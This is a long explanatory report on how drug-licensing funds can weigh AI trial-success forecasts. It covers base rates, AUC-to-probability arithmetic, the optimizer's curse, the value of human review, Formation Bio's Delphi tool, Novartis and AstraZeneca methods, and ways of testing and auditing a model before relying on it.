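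A buyer can combine the last two methods with little extra effort. Each reviewer writes down a probability before seeing the model's score or anyone else's, and the committee starts from the average. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting how often the AI helped and how often a right answer became wrong. A fund could make that count within weeks for the facts in a diligence file by checking a sample against original sources, but it would have to wait for the tr ​ial results to do the same for its forecasts.

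## How far should a high model score move a decision?

After committee members have written down their own forecasts, they must still decide how much weight to give the model's score. That weight depends mostly on the base rate, how well the model separates successes from failures, and how serious each kind of mistake would be. Simple arithmetic can combine these factors. The figures below are illustrative and do not value any real drug.

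### From a ranking to a probability

Suppose a fund ranks 1,000 assets, of which 100 would succeed, a base rate of 10%. Suppose also that the scores of the successes and of the failures each follow a normal, bell-shaped curve, and that both curves have the same spread. Let d be the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. If someone draws one success and one failure at random, the difference between their scores averages d and has a standard deviation of √2, so

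AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. An AUC of 0.92 corresponds to a d of 1.99, and an AUC of 0.72 to a d of 0.82. These are close to the best model's AUCs for predicting trial completion, on older and later trials, in Fezzi's study.

The fund wants to look at the top 100 assets. The cut-off score t, measured in standard deviations from the centre of the failures' curve, must satisfy

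100 × [1 − Φ(t − d)] + 900 × [1 − Φ(t)] = 100

The first term counts the successes above the cut-off and the second counts the failures.

| Illustrative shortlist | AUC 0.92 | AUC 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off t | 1.71 | 1.41 |
| Successes above the cut-off | 61 of 100 (61%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |
| Failures above the cut-off | 39 of 900 (4.3%) | 72 of 900 (8.0%) |
| Share of the shortlist that succeeds | 61% | 28% |

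Bayes' rule gives the same result in a form that is easier to reuse:

odds after the score = odds before × (share of successes that pass ÷ share of failures that pass)

A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. With the weaker model, successes are 3.5 times as likely as failures to make the shortlist (28% ÷ 8.0%), so being shortlisted raises the odds to 3.5 to 9, a 28% chance. With the stronger model, the ratio is about 14, which raises the odds to 14 to 9, a 61% chance.

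The base rate matters as much as the model. The next table repeats the calculation for other groups of assets.

| Illustrative base rate | Success rate in the top tenth, AUC 0.72 | Success rate in the top tenth, AUC 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 35% |
| 10% | 28% | 61% |
| 28% | 61% | 94% |

A mediocre model ranking assets with a 28% base rate of success produces as good a shortlist as an excellent model ranking assets with a 10% base rate. So if a seller reports that 61% of a model's top picks succeeded, the buyer can't tell much about the model without knowing which assets it ranked.

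Real scores may not follow normal curves. AUC also averages over the whole ranking, but a buyer acts only on the top of it, so two models with the same AUC can produce shortlists of different quality.

### The break-even probability

A higher probability should change a decision only if it crosses the point at which buying becomes worthwhile. Suppose a failure costs L = $50 million and a success brings a net gain of G = $200 million. Buying breaks even when p × G = (1 − p) × L, which gives

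break-even probability = L ÷ (L + G) = 50 ÷ 250 = 20%

In this illustration, purchases at the 10% base rate lose an average of $25 million each. Buying from the shortlist of even the weaker model, which has an AUC of 0.72, raises the success rate to 28% and turns that loss into an average gain of $20 million.

Individual assets vary widely around this average. A score of x multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two curves' heights at x, which is e^(dx − d²/2). For the last asset on the weaker model's shortlist, this ratio is about 2.3, which raises a 10% chance to only 20%. That asset just breaks even, and everything ranked below it loses money on average. With the stronger model, the last asset on the shortlist has a 32% chance, and the fund could profitably extend the list to about the top 14%. A fund that fixes the length of its shortlist before it knows how good the model is will probably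 buy too many assets or too few.

### Why the top score disappoints

Many tools score an asset's value instead of its probability of success, and the highest of many imperfect value estimates is usually too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average across all the options. As with MAGI's top-ranked molecules, part of the top-scoring asset's lead usually comes from error in its favour.

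Even with only three equally valuable options, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. With 30 options, the excess is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The excess shrinks when one option really is better than the others, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures after they found a mistake in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average excess is 0.54, not 0.22, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

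The remedy is to pull each score towards the average. Write a candidate's score as V = μ + ε, where μ is its true value and ε is the error. True values vary around an average m with standard deviation τ, and errors vary around zero with standard deviation σ. The best straight-line prediction of μ from V has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of V. If the errors are unrelated to the true values, the covariance is τ² and the variance of V is τ² + σ². Therefore

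corrected value = m + b × (V − m), where b = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

If the error is as large as the true variation, b is one half, so a buyer should expect half of any candidate's lead over the average to be real.

Suppose 100 candidates have τ and σ both equal to 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal curve averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55 units above the mean. The true value behind it averages half of that, 1.77, so a buyer who pays for 3.55 units gets half of them on average. The model is still useful, because a random pick would average zero. A perfect model would find a candidate worth 2.51 on average.

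*Product Development* (2019), an article by Gary Summers in Pharmaceutical Executive, applies this to drug portfolios. In one example, a company chooses among three projects, each worth $100 million, using estimates with a standard error of $75 million. The highest of the three estimates averages $163 million. Summers's simulations suggest that companies overvalue the drugs they advance to Phase III by 25% to 45%, even when no forecaster is biased.

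Summers estimates that between 67% and 76% of the variation in profit forecasts made just after Phase II is noise. He corrects for this with the formula above, using the average for similar drugs as m. If that average is $300 million, a new forecast is $1 billion and 70% of the variation is noise, the corrected forecast is 0.7 × $300 million + 0.3 × $1 billion, or $510 million. He suggests estimating the noise by comparing the spread of old forecasts with the spread of profits the drugs later earned, but this leaves out the failures because only launched drugs earn profits. Summers also thinks that once noise exceeds about 70%, companies do better with simpler methods and more flexibility than by trying to maximise forecast value.

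A buyer with many scored candidates can estimate m and τ from the candidates themselves. *SAGE* (2026), which covers software that tests alternative instructions for language models, did this with live results. The instructions' true effects had a standard deviation of 1.88 percentage points, while the typical measurement error was 3.05 points. That gives a b of about 0.28, so anyone choosing among the instructions should disregard nearly three quarters of an instruction's apparent lead over the average.

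If every score has the same error, the correction lowers the price but doesn't change the ranking. If the errors differ, the ranking can change. Suppose a little-studied drug scores 3 units above average with an error of 2, and a well-studied one scores 1.5 with an error of 0.5. With τ equal to 1, the values of b are 0.2 and 0.8, and the corrected scores are 0.6 and 1.2, so the well-studied drug is the better choice. An uncorrected ranking therefore puts too many little-studied drugs at the top, and a reviewer can spot the problem by checking how much evidence supports each leading drug.

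Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the correction needs an average and a spread, which someone must also estimate. A buyer who compares a new kind of drug with the wrong class will pull its score towards the wrong average. This is a serious problem for unprecedented drugs, but leaving a score uncorrected amounts to assuming that it contains no error.

The best correction also depends on what the buyer wants. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the method that best estimates the value of a chosen option is not necessarily the one that best avoids choosing the wrong option. A licensing team negotiating a price needs an accurate estimate of the asset's value, while a committee choosing between two assets needs to avoid picking the wrong one.

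Correcting the 28% success rate in the earlier shortlist would apply the same correction twice, because that rate already accounts for failures that scored well by luck. Probabilities that are well calibrated for the assets in question also need no further correction.

### Better scores or more candidates?

AI makes it cheap to score more candidates, and a longer list has a better best candidate. But the gain is small unless the scores are good. In the notation above, the true value of the top-scoring candidate averages

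ρ × τ × E

where E is the average height of the largest of n draws from a standard normal curve, and ρ is the correlation between scores and true values, here τ ÷ √(τ² + σ²). E rises slowly, from 2.51 for 100 candidates to 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000.

| Illustrative true value of the top pick (τ = 1) | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 candidates | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
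| 1,000 candidates | 1.30 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 candidates | 1.54 | 1.93 | 2.31 |

With 1,000 candidates, raising the correlation between model scores and drug quality from 0.4 to 0.5 improves the selected drug more than scoring ten times as many candidates. Searching 100 candidates at a correlation of 0.6 finds almost as good a drug as searching 10,000 at 0.4.

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reaches this conclusion with a fuller model of drug research. It defines a tool's "predictive validity" as the correlation between the tool's scores and the eventual outcome in people. The model sets one threshold for the score a candidate needs to advance and another for how good it must be to succeed, then calculates what share of the advancing candidates are good enough. When between one in 100 and one in 100,000 candidates are good, raising the correlation by 0.1 often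 improves that share more than testing ten times as many candidates, and sometimes more than testing 100 times as many. If the correlation is very low, testing more candidates barely improves the share.

In *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, Scannell, Bosley and colleagues give an example in which one candidate in 1,000 is good and a company picks the highest-scoring of 10,000. Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the chance that the pick is good, from 5% to 10%. With the correlation still at 0.4, the company would have to test about 40 times as many candidates to reach 10%.

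In the 1930s, Gerhard Domagk found the first sulfa drug after testing probably a few hundred dyes, partly in infected mice. Decades later, companies screened around ten million compounds against isolated bacterial targets and found far less. Scannell and colleagues calculate that the best of 200 compounds, chosen by a test whose results have a 0.8 correlation with effects in people, is more likely to work in people than the best of ten million chosen by a test with a 0.2 correlation. They assumed those correlations, though, and later searches may also have been harder because the early ones had already found the easier antibiotics.

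The argument applies best to discovery and laboratory work. Scannell and colleagues say it is less relevant from Phase I onwards, where more than about 10% of candidates are good. It is also hard to act on, because nobody can measure the correlation directly. Rejected candidates never reach patients, so their true value is unknown. It would also take hundreds of cases to reliably tell a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7. Scannell has sold consulting services to companies that develop such tests, and so has an interest in persuading the industry of their value.

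For a buyer, the practical difficulty is that a standard valuation cannot distinguish a good test from a poor one. Mellnik and Scannell (2025), in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, point out that it uses only the share of drugs that pass each stage. That share combines two groups:

share that pass = P(good) × share of good drugs that pass + P(bad) × share of bad drugs that pass

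Suppose 30% of drugs entering a trial are good. A precise trial passes 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, so 24% + 7% = 31% of all drugs pass. A noisy trial passes 45% and 25% respectively, so 13.5% + 17.5% = 31% pass. Of the drugs that pass, 77% are good after the precise trial, compared with 44% after the noisy one. A valuation based on the pass rate would give both groups the same price.

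A better test is also more valuable in some situations than in others. In Mellnik and Scannell's example, where 39% of drugs pass, raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the chance of a profitable drug by 18%, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 1.5%. The pass mark is so lenient that many mediocre drugs get through however accurate the test is. A company in that position would gain more from setting a stricter pass mark than from improving the test.

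### What a human review is worth

The inequality for when review helps counts all mistakes equally. Putting a price on each kind of mistake shows what a review is worth. Let p be the share of picks that are good, c the share of bad picks that the review stops, and s the share of good picks that it stops by mistake. With L and G as before, the value of the review per pick is

value = (1 − p) × c × L − p × s × G

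Take the weaker model's shortlist, where 28% of picks are good. A failure costs $50 million and a success brings $200 million. If the review stops 30% of bad picks and 5% of good ones, then

0.72 × 0.30 × $50 million − 0.28 × 0.05 × $200 million = $10.8 million − $2.8 million = $8 million

Before subtracting its cost, the review raises the average value of a pick from $20 million to $28 million, although the reviewers miss 70% of the bad ones.

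Reviewers add value here only if they stop bad picks at least 1.6 times as often as good ones. If they rejected 10% of picks at random, they would stop equal shares of good and bad ones and lose $2 million per pick, because the average pick is profitable.

The review loses its entire $8 million value if reviewers copy the model. Every pick reaches them because it scored well, so reviewers who trust the score approve everything. Both c and s are then zero, but the fund still pays for the review. If reviewers drop only a share k of their objections after seeing the score, whether or not the objections were right, the review is worth (1 − k) × $8 million. Clinicians in the ear study gave way to the AI in 79% of their disagreements with it. At that rate, the review is worth $1.7 million.

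Independent reviewers can also become unnecessary. In this example, the review stops paying for itself once 60% of picks are good. With the stronger model, 61% are good, and the same review loses about $0.25 million per pick. A fund that buys a better model may therefore want to use reviewers only for doubtful cases.

### Checks that share the same mistakes

Two checks are far more powerful if their errors are unrelated. The weaker model's shortlist multiplies the odds of success by 3.5, which raises a 10% chance to 28%. A second check with the same power and independent errors would multiply the odds by 3.5 again, raising the chance to 58%. If the second check only repeated the first, the chance would stay at 28%, and a buyer who multiplied the odds again would wrongly estimate it at 58%.

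Scannell and Bosley found that a second check can make the selection worse when its results closely follow those of the first check but correlate only weakly with outcomes in patients. If a model overrates drugs that resemble past successes, and reviewers like the same resemblance, they will tend to approve the drugs the model overrated and question unfamiliar ones, some of which are good. If the review stopped 5% of bad picks and 10% of good ones, it would lose $3.8 million per pick.

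More reviewers do not solve the problem. If n people make errors of the same size, and r is the correlation between any two people's errors, then

variance of the average error = variance of one person's error × [r + (1 − r) ÷ n]

Averaging the judgments of five independent reviewers reduces the error variance by 80% compared with a single reviewer. If all five have read the same AI summary and the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.8, averaging reduces it by only 16%, about as much as 1.2 independent reviewers would.

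Scannell looks for what he calls "uncorrelated wrongness". In the interview *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* (Lubroth), he describes 12 blinded studies in which a type of compound protected the nervous systems of macaques, rats, mice and pigs against very different injuries. Each animal model could be misleading, but probably for different reasons, so their agreement is stronger evidence than 12 repetitions of one experiment would be. The evidence persuaded him to co-found a company to develop the compounds, so he has a stake in that interpretation. Drugs for degenerative brain diseases have often failed in people after succeeding in animals, and even varied animal studies may share weaknesses.

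### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Base rates change, and a buyer who uses an old one will misread the scores. In Citeline's figures, the chance of approval from Phase I fell from 10.4% to 6.7%. A score that multiplies the odds by 3.5 raises the first figure to 29% and the second to 20%. In the earlier example, the purchase is good at 29% but only breaks even at 20%. The multiplier can change too. Mellnik and Scannell show that a tool's rates of correct and false approvals depend on the candidates it receives, so two companies using the same tool may get different results. A model that was very good at screening out weak assets may be much less useful on a list from which specialists have already removed them.

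Real decisions also rarely involve just one possible gain and one possible loss. If a success were worth $1 billion instead of $200 million, the review in the example would lose $3.2 million per pick, because each good drug it stopped would cost more. A fund looking for a few very large successes should therefore be slower to reject an odd but promising asset. A fund can also rely on averages more than a company with a single product can. If each purchase has a 28% chance of success and the results are independent, a fund with ten drugs has a 4% chance that all of them fail. A company with one drug has a 72% chance of losing everything, so it may sensibly refuse a purchase that is profitable on average.

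Harm to patients does not belong in the same sum. If a serious injury were given a price and added to L, a higher sales forecast would justify more injuries, even though the sales would do nothing for the people who were hurt. Stopping a good drug also harms the patients it would have helped, and the drug's profit is a poor measure of that loss. A committee can avoid trading injuries against sales by setting safety conditions that an asset must meet whatever its score, and using the arithmetic only to choose among the assets that meet them.

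The committee also has to count missed safety problems separately when it measures the review's catch rate. A review that stops 30% of bad picks might stop many drugs that would have failed harmlessly and none that would have injured someone, and its financial value would still be $8 million per pick.

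## How do organisations test a model before relying on it?

A buyer has to measure the accuracy of its model and its reviewers on its own work, because its assets, staff and deadlines differ from those in published benchmarks. Formation Bio has described in some detail how it tries to do this with Delphi, the tool that forecasts trials for its drug purchases. Novartis and AstraZeneca have published decision methods that predate current AI tools and are useful for comparison.

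### How Delphi produces a forecast

Delphi estimates the chance that a drug will meet the primary endpoint of a particular trial. According to Formation Bio's *Introducing Delphi*, separate agents gather evidence on five subjects: what the target does, whether changing it should affect the disease, the drug itself, comparable earlier trials, and human genetics. The genetic evidence comes from large datasets such as UK Biobank, which links people's DNA to their health records.

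A coordinating model turns this evidence into scores. On safety, it scores the side effects seen so far with the drug and its class, and whether the trial's monitoring is adequate for the known risks. On efficacy, it scores the plausibility of the mechanism, the drug's results in patients, and how the drug compares with earlier ones for the same disease and target. Each score has a confidence interval. As development proceeds, the weighting shifts from mechanism towards clinical data.

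The output is an overall probability with upper and lower bounds, the reasoning behind it, and a list of strengths, risks and "critical unknowns". These unknowns are gaps in the evidence that a laboratory study or a change to the trial could fill before Formation Bio commits money. A committee may find them more useful than the probability, because it can act on them.

Before a trial's results come out, Formation Bio stores each forecast with a time stamp in a record that nobody can edit. When new evidence arrives, Delphi adds a new forecast and keeps the old one. Recording forecasts before the results are known prevents the leakage and memorisation that inflate scores on past trials, but the company must still choose which forecast to grade. A forecast made a week before the results, after a rival's trial has reported, will usually be more accurate than the one the committee had when it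 bought the drug. To judge its purchases, the company should grade the forecast the committee had at the time.

Formation Bio presents locking as its answer to "illusory generalizability", which it explains as a model memorising outcomes it has already seen. The phrase comes from the schizophrenia study by Chekroud and colleagues, who found that models that worked in one trial failed in the next. Locking does not prevent this different problem, so the company also needs separate results for the kinds of drug it buys.

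### Abdakibart: a correct forecast of a modest result

The main published example is abdakibart, Avalo Therapeutics' antibody for hidradenitis suppurativa, a disease that causes painful lumps and abscesses under the skin. Delphi correctly predicted that the Phase II LOTUS trial would meet its primary endpoint. Delphi's scores reflected a mixed record for earlier drugs, a clean safety profile and a plausible mechanism.

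The endpoint was the share of patients whose count of abscesses and inflamed nodules had fallen by at least 75% at week 16. Dermatology Times' *Avalo Therapeutics Reports Topline Phase 2 Success for Abdakibart in Hidradenitis Suppurativa* (2026) gives response rates of 42.2% and 42.9% for the two doses and 25.6% for placebo, an average gain of 16.9 percentage points. Fierce Biotech's *Avalo's phase 2 skin disease win fuels pursuit of AbbVie* reports that Avalo's chief executive had said in March that anything over 20 points would be a clear win. An unusually high placebo response reduced the gain, and the result was still statistically significant partly because Avalo had enrolled more patients than it first planned. A forecast that a trial will meet its endpoint can therefore come true because the trial was large, even if the drug does less than the company hoped.

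Results for lutikizumab, a similar antibody from AbbVie, show how much this matters to a buyer. In Phase II, 38.5% of patients on the weekly dose responded, 21 points more than the 17.5% on placebo. *Lutikizumab Improves HS Pain, Flares in Phase 3 INTREPID Study* (Smith, 2026) reports that the drug also beat placebo in the 1,400-patient Phase III trial, but by only 8 points (31.4% against 23.4%). A forecast of "endpoint met" would have been correct for either gain, although the larger one would probably be worth far more. Avalo Therapeutics (2026) plans to start abdakibart's own Phase III programme in the first half of 2027.

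### What a handful of examples can show

Avalo announced the LOTUS result on 5 May 2026 (Avalo Therapeutics, *News, events & presentations*), and Formation Bio published its account of the forecast on 3 June (Formation Bio, *Articles by Jiho Park*). Outsiders therefore have only Formation Bio's word that the forecast came first. BioinvestGPT avoided this problem by giving its forecasts to Reuters in advance. A company that wants to keep its forecasts secret could instead publish a cryptographic hash of each one in advance, a short code that others can later use to check that the file has not changed.

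Formation Bio describes two other cases without naming the drugs. One drug was the first of its kind to block two targets at once. Delphi's forecast put its chance of success above the base rate, with the caveat that nobody had shown that blocking both targets was better than blocking one. The trial succeeded and found no safety problems. In the other case, Delphi found evidence for a positive result but gave it too little weight against the general scepticism about the drug, even though Formation Bio says that Delphi reasons from data while general-purpose models reason from consensus.

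The company responds by adding "structured contrarian analysis", in which the model identifies what would have to be true for the less likely outcome to happen. In BioPharma Dive's *Formation Bio taps Biogen, Pfizer alum to tackle R&D's 'boring middle'* (2026), the company's head of research, Ehlers, similarly calls scepticism about one's own favourite hypotheses a "survival skill" in a field with a lot of groupthink.

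Neither the June post nor Formation Bio's November 2026 description of Delphi gives an overall accuracy figure. Three cases chosen by the developer cannot replace one, because coin tosses would get at least two out of three right half the time, and readers do not know how many other forecasts Delphi had made. The method may also have changed since June. The November description divides the probability into exposure (whether enough of the drug gets where it needs to go), target engagement, mechanism and safety. If this scoring is new, the June forecasts are weaker evidence about the current version.

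A convincing record would include every forecast, and it would need many of them. If 100 Phase II trials had reported and 28 had succeeded, an AUC of 0.65 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.53 to 0.77. With 400 trials, the interval would narrow to about 0.59 to 0.71. Delphi could reach samples this large because it also scores other companies' trials.

The purchases themselves will provide much less evidence, because Formation Bio's fund plans to make only 10 to 15. If a fund picked 15 Phase II drugs, each with the usual 28% chance of success, six or more would succeed about 22% of the time by luck alone. Formation Bio also expects major milestones two to four years after each purchase, so it will probably make many of its purchases before the first drugs reach those milestones.

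### Novartis: a sceptical starting point

Drug companies often start with an industry success rate and let the project team adjust it. Hampson, Bornkamp and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the assessment of the probability of success*, object that such adjustments are inconsistent and open to bias. They describe a method developed at Novartis for drugs that have finished Phase II. The method counts a drug as successful only if its Phase III trials are positive and show no safety problem serious enough to end the programme, the regulator approves it, and its effects are large enough for health systems or insurers to pay for it. The third condition addresses the weakness in the abdakibart forecast.

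The calculation starts from a mixture of two assumptions about the drug's true effect, μ:

starting belief about μ = ω × (no useful effect) + (1 − ω) × (effect close to the target)

Each term in brackets is a bell curve, and ω is the weight on the pessimistic one. Novartis chooses ω so that a standard development programme would succeed as often as similar programmes have in the past. For one anonymised drug in the heart, kidney and metabolic field, ω was 0.23. Novartis then updates this starting belief with the Phase II data. A large trial can outweigh the starting belief, while a striking result from a small trial is pulled back towards it. Drugs reach Phase III partly because their Phase II results were lucky, and the method corrects for this, which is the same problem as the optimizer's curse. One earlier proposal was to cut every Phase II result by 10%, which ignores the size of the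 trial.

Phase II trials are usually too small to reveal rare side effects, so the estimate of safety risk comes from industry data. In the example, the drug had a 30% chance of failing Phase III, and safety problems cause about 15% of such failures outside cancer. The chance of avoiding a safety failure is therefore 1 − 0.30 × 0.15, or about 96%.

Finally, the team rates five remaining risks as low, medium or high: the regulator's expectations, newly emerging safety concerns, secondary endpoints, quality problems, and manufacturing or formulation. To turn the ratings into numbers, Novartis invited 46 senior staff to estimate how many of 100 imaginary programmes with a given set of ratings would fail, and used 30 replies. The team uses their answers to adjust the odds of approval. For example, if the experts expect 75% of programmes with certain ratings to succeed, compared with 90% normally,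 the odds fall from 9 to 3. Dividing a drug's own odds by three would lower its chance of approval from 88% to 71%.

An outsider could follow each of these steps, but the method still depends heavily on human judgement. In the example, Phase II had measured a biomarker, while Phase III would count medical events and deaths. The model gave a 99.8% chance that the drug would improve the biomarker again, but four Novartis experts had to estimate whether that improvement would mean better outcomes for patients. Three of them belonged to the drug's own team. Given how optimistic lead investigators are about their own trials, a buyer copying the method should use more outsiders. The example illustrates the method but does not test it, because the Phase III results were not yet available.

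The estimate can change while a trial is running. *Duke Industry Statistical Symposium 2026* (2026), a talk that builds on the Novartis method, treats passing a futility check as partial information, because the company learns that the interim result was above a certain line but not by how much. If a trial has a 50% chance of success, and the check stops 40% of trials that would fail and 5% of those that would succeed, passing it raises the chance of success to 61%. A seller who presents a pass as proof that the drug works is therefore overstating the evidence.

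### AstraZeneca: before and after a new checklist

AstraZeneca revised its research strategy in 2011 after several years of below-average productivity. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) reviewed the company's small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010 and derived the "5R" framework, which requires teams to show that they have the right target, tissue, safety, patient and commercial potential. The company also encouraged teams to look for reasons to stop a project as well as to continue it. It later reported that the share of drug candidates that got through Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

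That is a large improvement, but the comparison cannot show how much of it the framework caused. A company that changes course after an unusually bad period will probably do better afterwards anyway. AstraZeneca also improved its methods for choosing doses and testing safety at the same time. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) points out that the figures cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and argues that novel biology is a better test.

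An outside count is less favourable to AstraZeneca, though it measures something different. Schuhmacher and colleagues, one of whom works at Novartis, compared the number of drugs that entered trials with the number of first approvals between 2006 and 2022. AstraZeneca had 17 approvals from 129 drugs, or 13.2%, against 16.7% for Novartis and an average of 14.3% for 18 large companies. Those years include AstraZeneca's bad period as well as its recovery, so the count does not refute the company's claim.

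Such rates can be unstable. Pfizer reported that 9% of its drugs went from first human test to approval through 2019, and 21% through 2020, according to Fierce Biotech's *Pfizer reports big jump in clinical trial success rate*. Pfizer's *Breaking Industry Standards with Lightspeed* puts the rate at 18% by the end of 2022. A company's judgement is unlikely to become more than twice as good in a year. A few extra approvals, or a bad year dropping out of the calculation, could produce much of the change.

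A company can raise its success rate by refusing difficult projects, so a higher rate is not always better. IQVIA, which sells data and advice to drug companies, warns against simply maximising success rates across all of research and development. AbbVie had the lowest rate in the count by Schuhmacher and colleagues, at 8.1%, yet its drug Humira earned nearly $200 billion.

### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

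A buyer can avoid many of these problems by comparing decisions made with and without the model over the same period.

| Test | What the organisation does | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective score | Runs the model on finished trials | That a poor model is poor | Whether a good score reflects leaked or memorised results |
| Locked forecasts | Stores forecasts before results appear | Accuracy on trials that went ahead | Whether the staff would have done as well |
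| Silent running | Scores live files but hides the scores from reviewers | Where the model and the staff disagree, and who was right | What reviewers do once they see the scores |
| Random assignment | Chooses by lot which files reviewers assess with AI | Whether AI improves their work | Slow or rare outcomes, unless there are many files |

*Retrospective scores* are common because they take little effort to produce. A poster from Purdue Data Mine (2026), on a go/no-go tool for Johnson & Johnson, reports an AUC of 0.799 and a Brier score of 0.184 on data held back from training. OpenAI and its partner Babylon report an AUC of 0.84 on a blinded set of studies, but Fierce Biotech's *With fine-tuned AI models, OpenAI, Babylon aim to predict clinical trial successes* notes that the companies gave no breakdown by stage of development. Mixing stages can make a model look better, because its score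 rises if it just gives Phase III trials a higher chance of success than Phase II trials.

Insilico claims 79% accuracy for its trial-forecasting tool, inClinico, which used data from 55,653 Phase II trials. The company's chief executive explained the claim in an interview with Drug Discovery and Development. At Citeline's rates, predicting that every trial would fail would be 72% accurate.

*Locked forecasts* test the model alone. Buyers also need to know how it compares with their staff, so in *silent running* the staff make their own forecasts on the same files. Only the files on which the model and staff disagree help to show which is better, and these accumulate slowly. For example, a fund might run its model silently on 200 files, find that the model and the reviewers disagree on 40, and later learn the results for 25 of those. If the model was right in 16 and the reviewers in nine,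 the model looks better, but 25 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 23% of the time. Silent running can test the model more quickly on facts, such as a drug's owner or stage of development, because staff can look them up.

*Random assignment* is the only one of the four that fairly measures what happens when people use the model. A reviewer may defer too much to a good model or ignore it, and neither habit shows up while the scores are hidden. The fund randomly assigns each file to be reviewed with or without AI, so that easy and difficult files are divided fairly between the two groups. If reviewers without AI catch 60% of errors planted in the files, about 80 files in each group would give the fund a good chance of detecting an improvement to 80%. Detecting a rise in Phase II success from 28% to 35% would take nearly 700 drugs in each group, which is more than any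 fund will buy. A randomised test can therefore show whether AI makes the file more accurate, but to judge whether it leads to better drugs, the fund must rely on locked forecasts of other companies' trials.

### Turning test results into rules

A good test result justifies giving a model specific permissions rather than trusting it in general. Ang and colleagues distinguish what an agent is able to do from what it has authority to decide. For instance, an agent that can change a statistical model may not have permission to change the main analysis. They propose listing the agent's permissions for each kind of decision, from the choice of data to the final report, with stricter checks on decisions that have greater consequences. Their proposal concerns biological data analysis and is not an established standard, but a drug buyer could use the same approach.

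*Score thresholds* determine which assets get more attention. A fund that breaks even at a 20% chance of success might send assets above 30% to full diligence, drop those below 10%, and require a second opinion on those in between, where a small forecast error could reverse the decision. The less accurate the model has been in tests, the wider the middle band should be. The fund should set the thresholds before it sees the scores, because a team that wants a deal could otherwise move them.

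A mandatory second opinion also makes sense when the first reviewer's estimate differs widely from the model's, say by 20 percentage points. The second reviewer should not see either estimate.

*Override logs* record each time someone rejects the model's advice, with the date, the score, the person's own estimate and the reason. They should also record every rerun with different inputs, so that nobody can keep rerunning the model unnoticed until the score improves. After a few years, the fund can check which reasons were good. If overrides based on data-room evidence usually prove right and those based on general unease do not, it can allow the first kind freely and ask for a second opinion on the others. The fund should start a new log for each new version of the model, because people may have learned to correct faults that the new version no longer has.

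### Buying evidence before buying the drug

Delphi's critical unknowns also suggest that buyers should pay for an experiment that could change their decision before they make the main commitment. Suppose an asset has a 25% chance of success and would gain $200 million if it worked and lose $50 million if it failed. Buying it now has an expected gain of $12.5 million. A $2 million laboratory study would give a favourable result for 90% of drugs that go on to succeed and 50% of those that go on to fail. A favourable result would raise the chance of success to 37.5%. An unfavourable one would lower it to about 6%, and the buyer would not buy. With the study, the expected gain rises to about $24 million after subtracting the study's cost.

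The same study would be a waste of money if the asset had a 60% chance of success, because even after an unfavourable result the chance would be 23% and the purchase would still be worthwhile. A team should therefore write down in advance which result would make it stop. If no result would, the study may add to the documentation but cannot improve the decision. The seller also has to agree to wait, and may want a fee for excluding other bidders.

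*Payments tied to milestones* limit how much a buyer overpays if a forecast turns out to be too high. Instead of paying $50 million at once, a buyer could offer $15 million now and $125 million if the drug passes Phase II. At a 28% chance of success, both offers cost $50 million on average. If the true chance is only 10%, the staged offer costs $27.5 million on average, while the single payment is still $50 million. A seller who believes the chance is 40% would value the staged offer at $65 million, so the two sides can reach a deal even when their forecasts differ.

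If a milestone payment depends only on meeting the primary endpoint, a result like abdakibart's triggers it in full, even though the effect was smaller than Avalo wanted. A buyer could make part of the payment depend on a gain of at least 20 points over placebo. The buyer usually runs the trial after the purchase, so the seller will want protection against delays or a change of endpoint that would let the buyer avoid paying.

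### Drugs that nobody tests after the model rejects them

There is a good case for letting a proven model make the first cut alone. Formation Bio's early search returned more than 8,000 drugs. Spending even half an hour on each, which is too short for a serious review, would take 4,000 hours, or about a year's work for two people. Tired reviewers would also reject some good drugs that the model had ranked correctly. A rejection at this stage costs no money, harms no patient and is easy to reverse if someone later asks about the drug.

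Organisations rarely check how many good drugs a model has missed. Suppose a model shortlists 400 of 8,000 drugs for a fund, and 120 of those 400 would succeed. The fund sees a success rate of 30%. If 150 drugs on the original list would succeed, the model found 80% of them. If 400 would succeed, it found only 30%. The shortlist looks the same in both cases because the missed drugs are among the 7,600 that the fund never tested. Retraining the model on the shortlist's results would not reveal them either.

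A fund can estimate how many promising drugs the model wrongly rejects by having specialists review a random sample of rejected drugs without telling them that the model rejected them. If they review 300 and find none worth pursuing, the true share is probably below 1%. But 1% of 7,600 rejected drugs is 76, several times as many as Formation Bio's fund intends to buy. Specialists can also overlook the same promising drugs as the model, so the fund might put a few randomly chosen rejects through inexpensive laboratory tests.

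Other companies' trials provide a further check at no cost, because they include some drugs that the model scored low. These drugs are not a fair sample, since their owners had some reason to think them promising, but their results are the best available evidence of what the model misses. The model should be allowed to reject drugs without human review only while these checks continue, and only in the first round of screening, because a mistaken purchase is much harder to reverse than a mistaken rejection at that stage.

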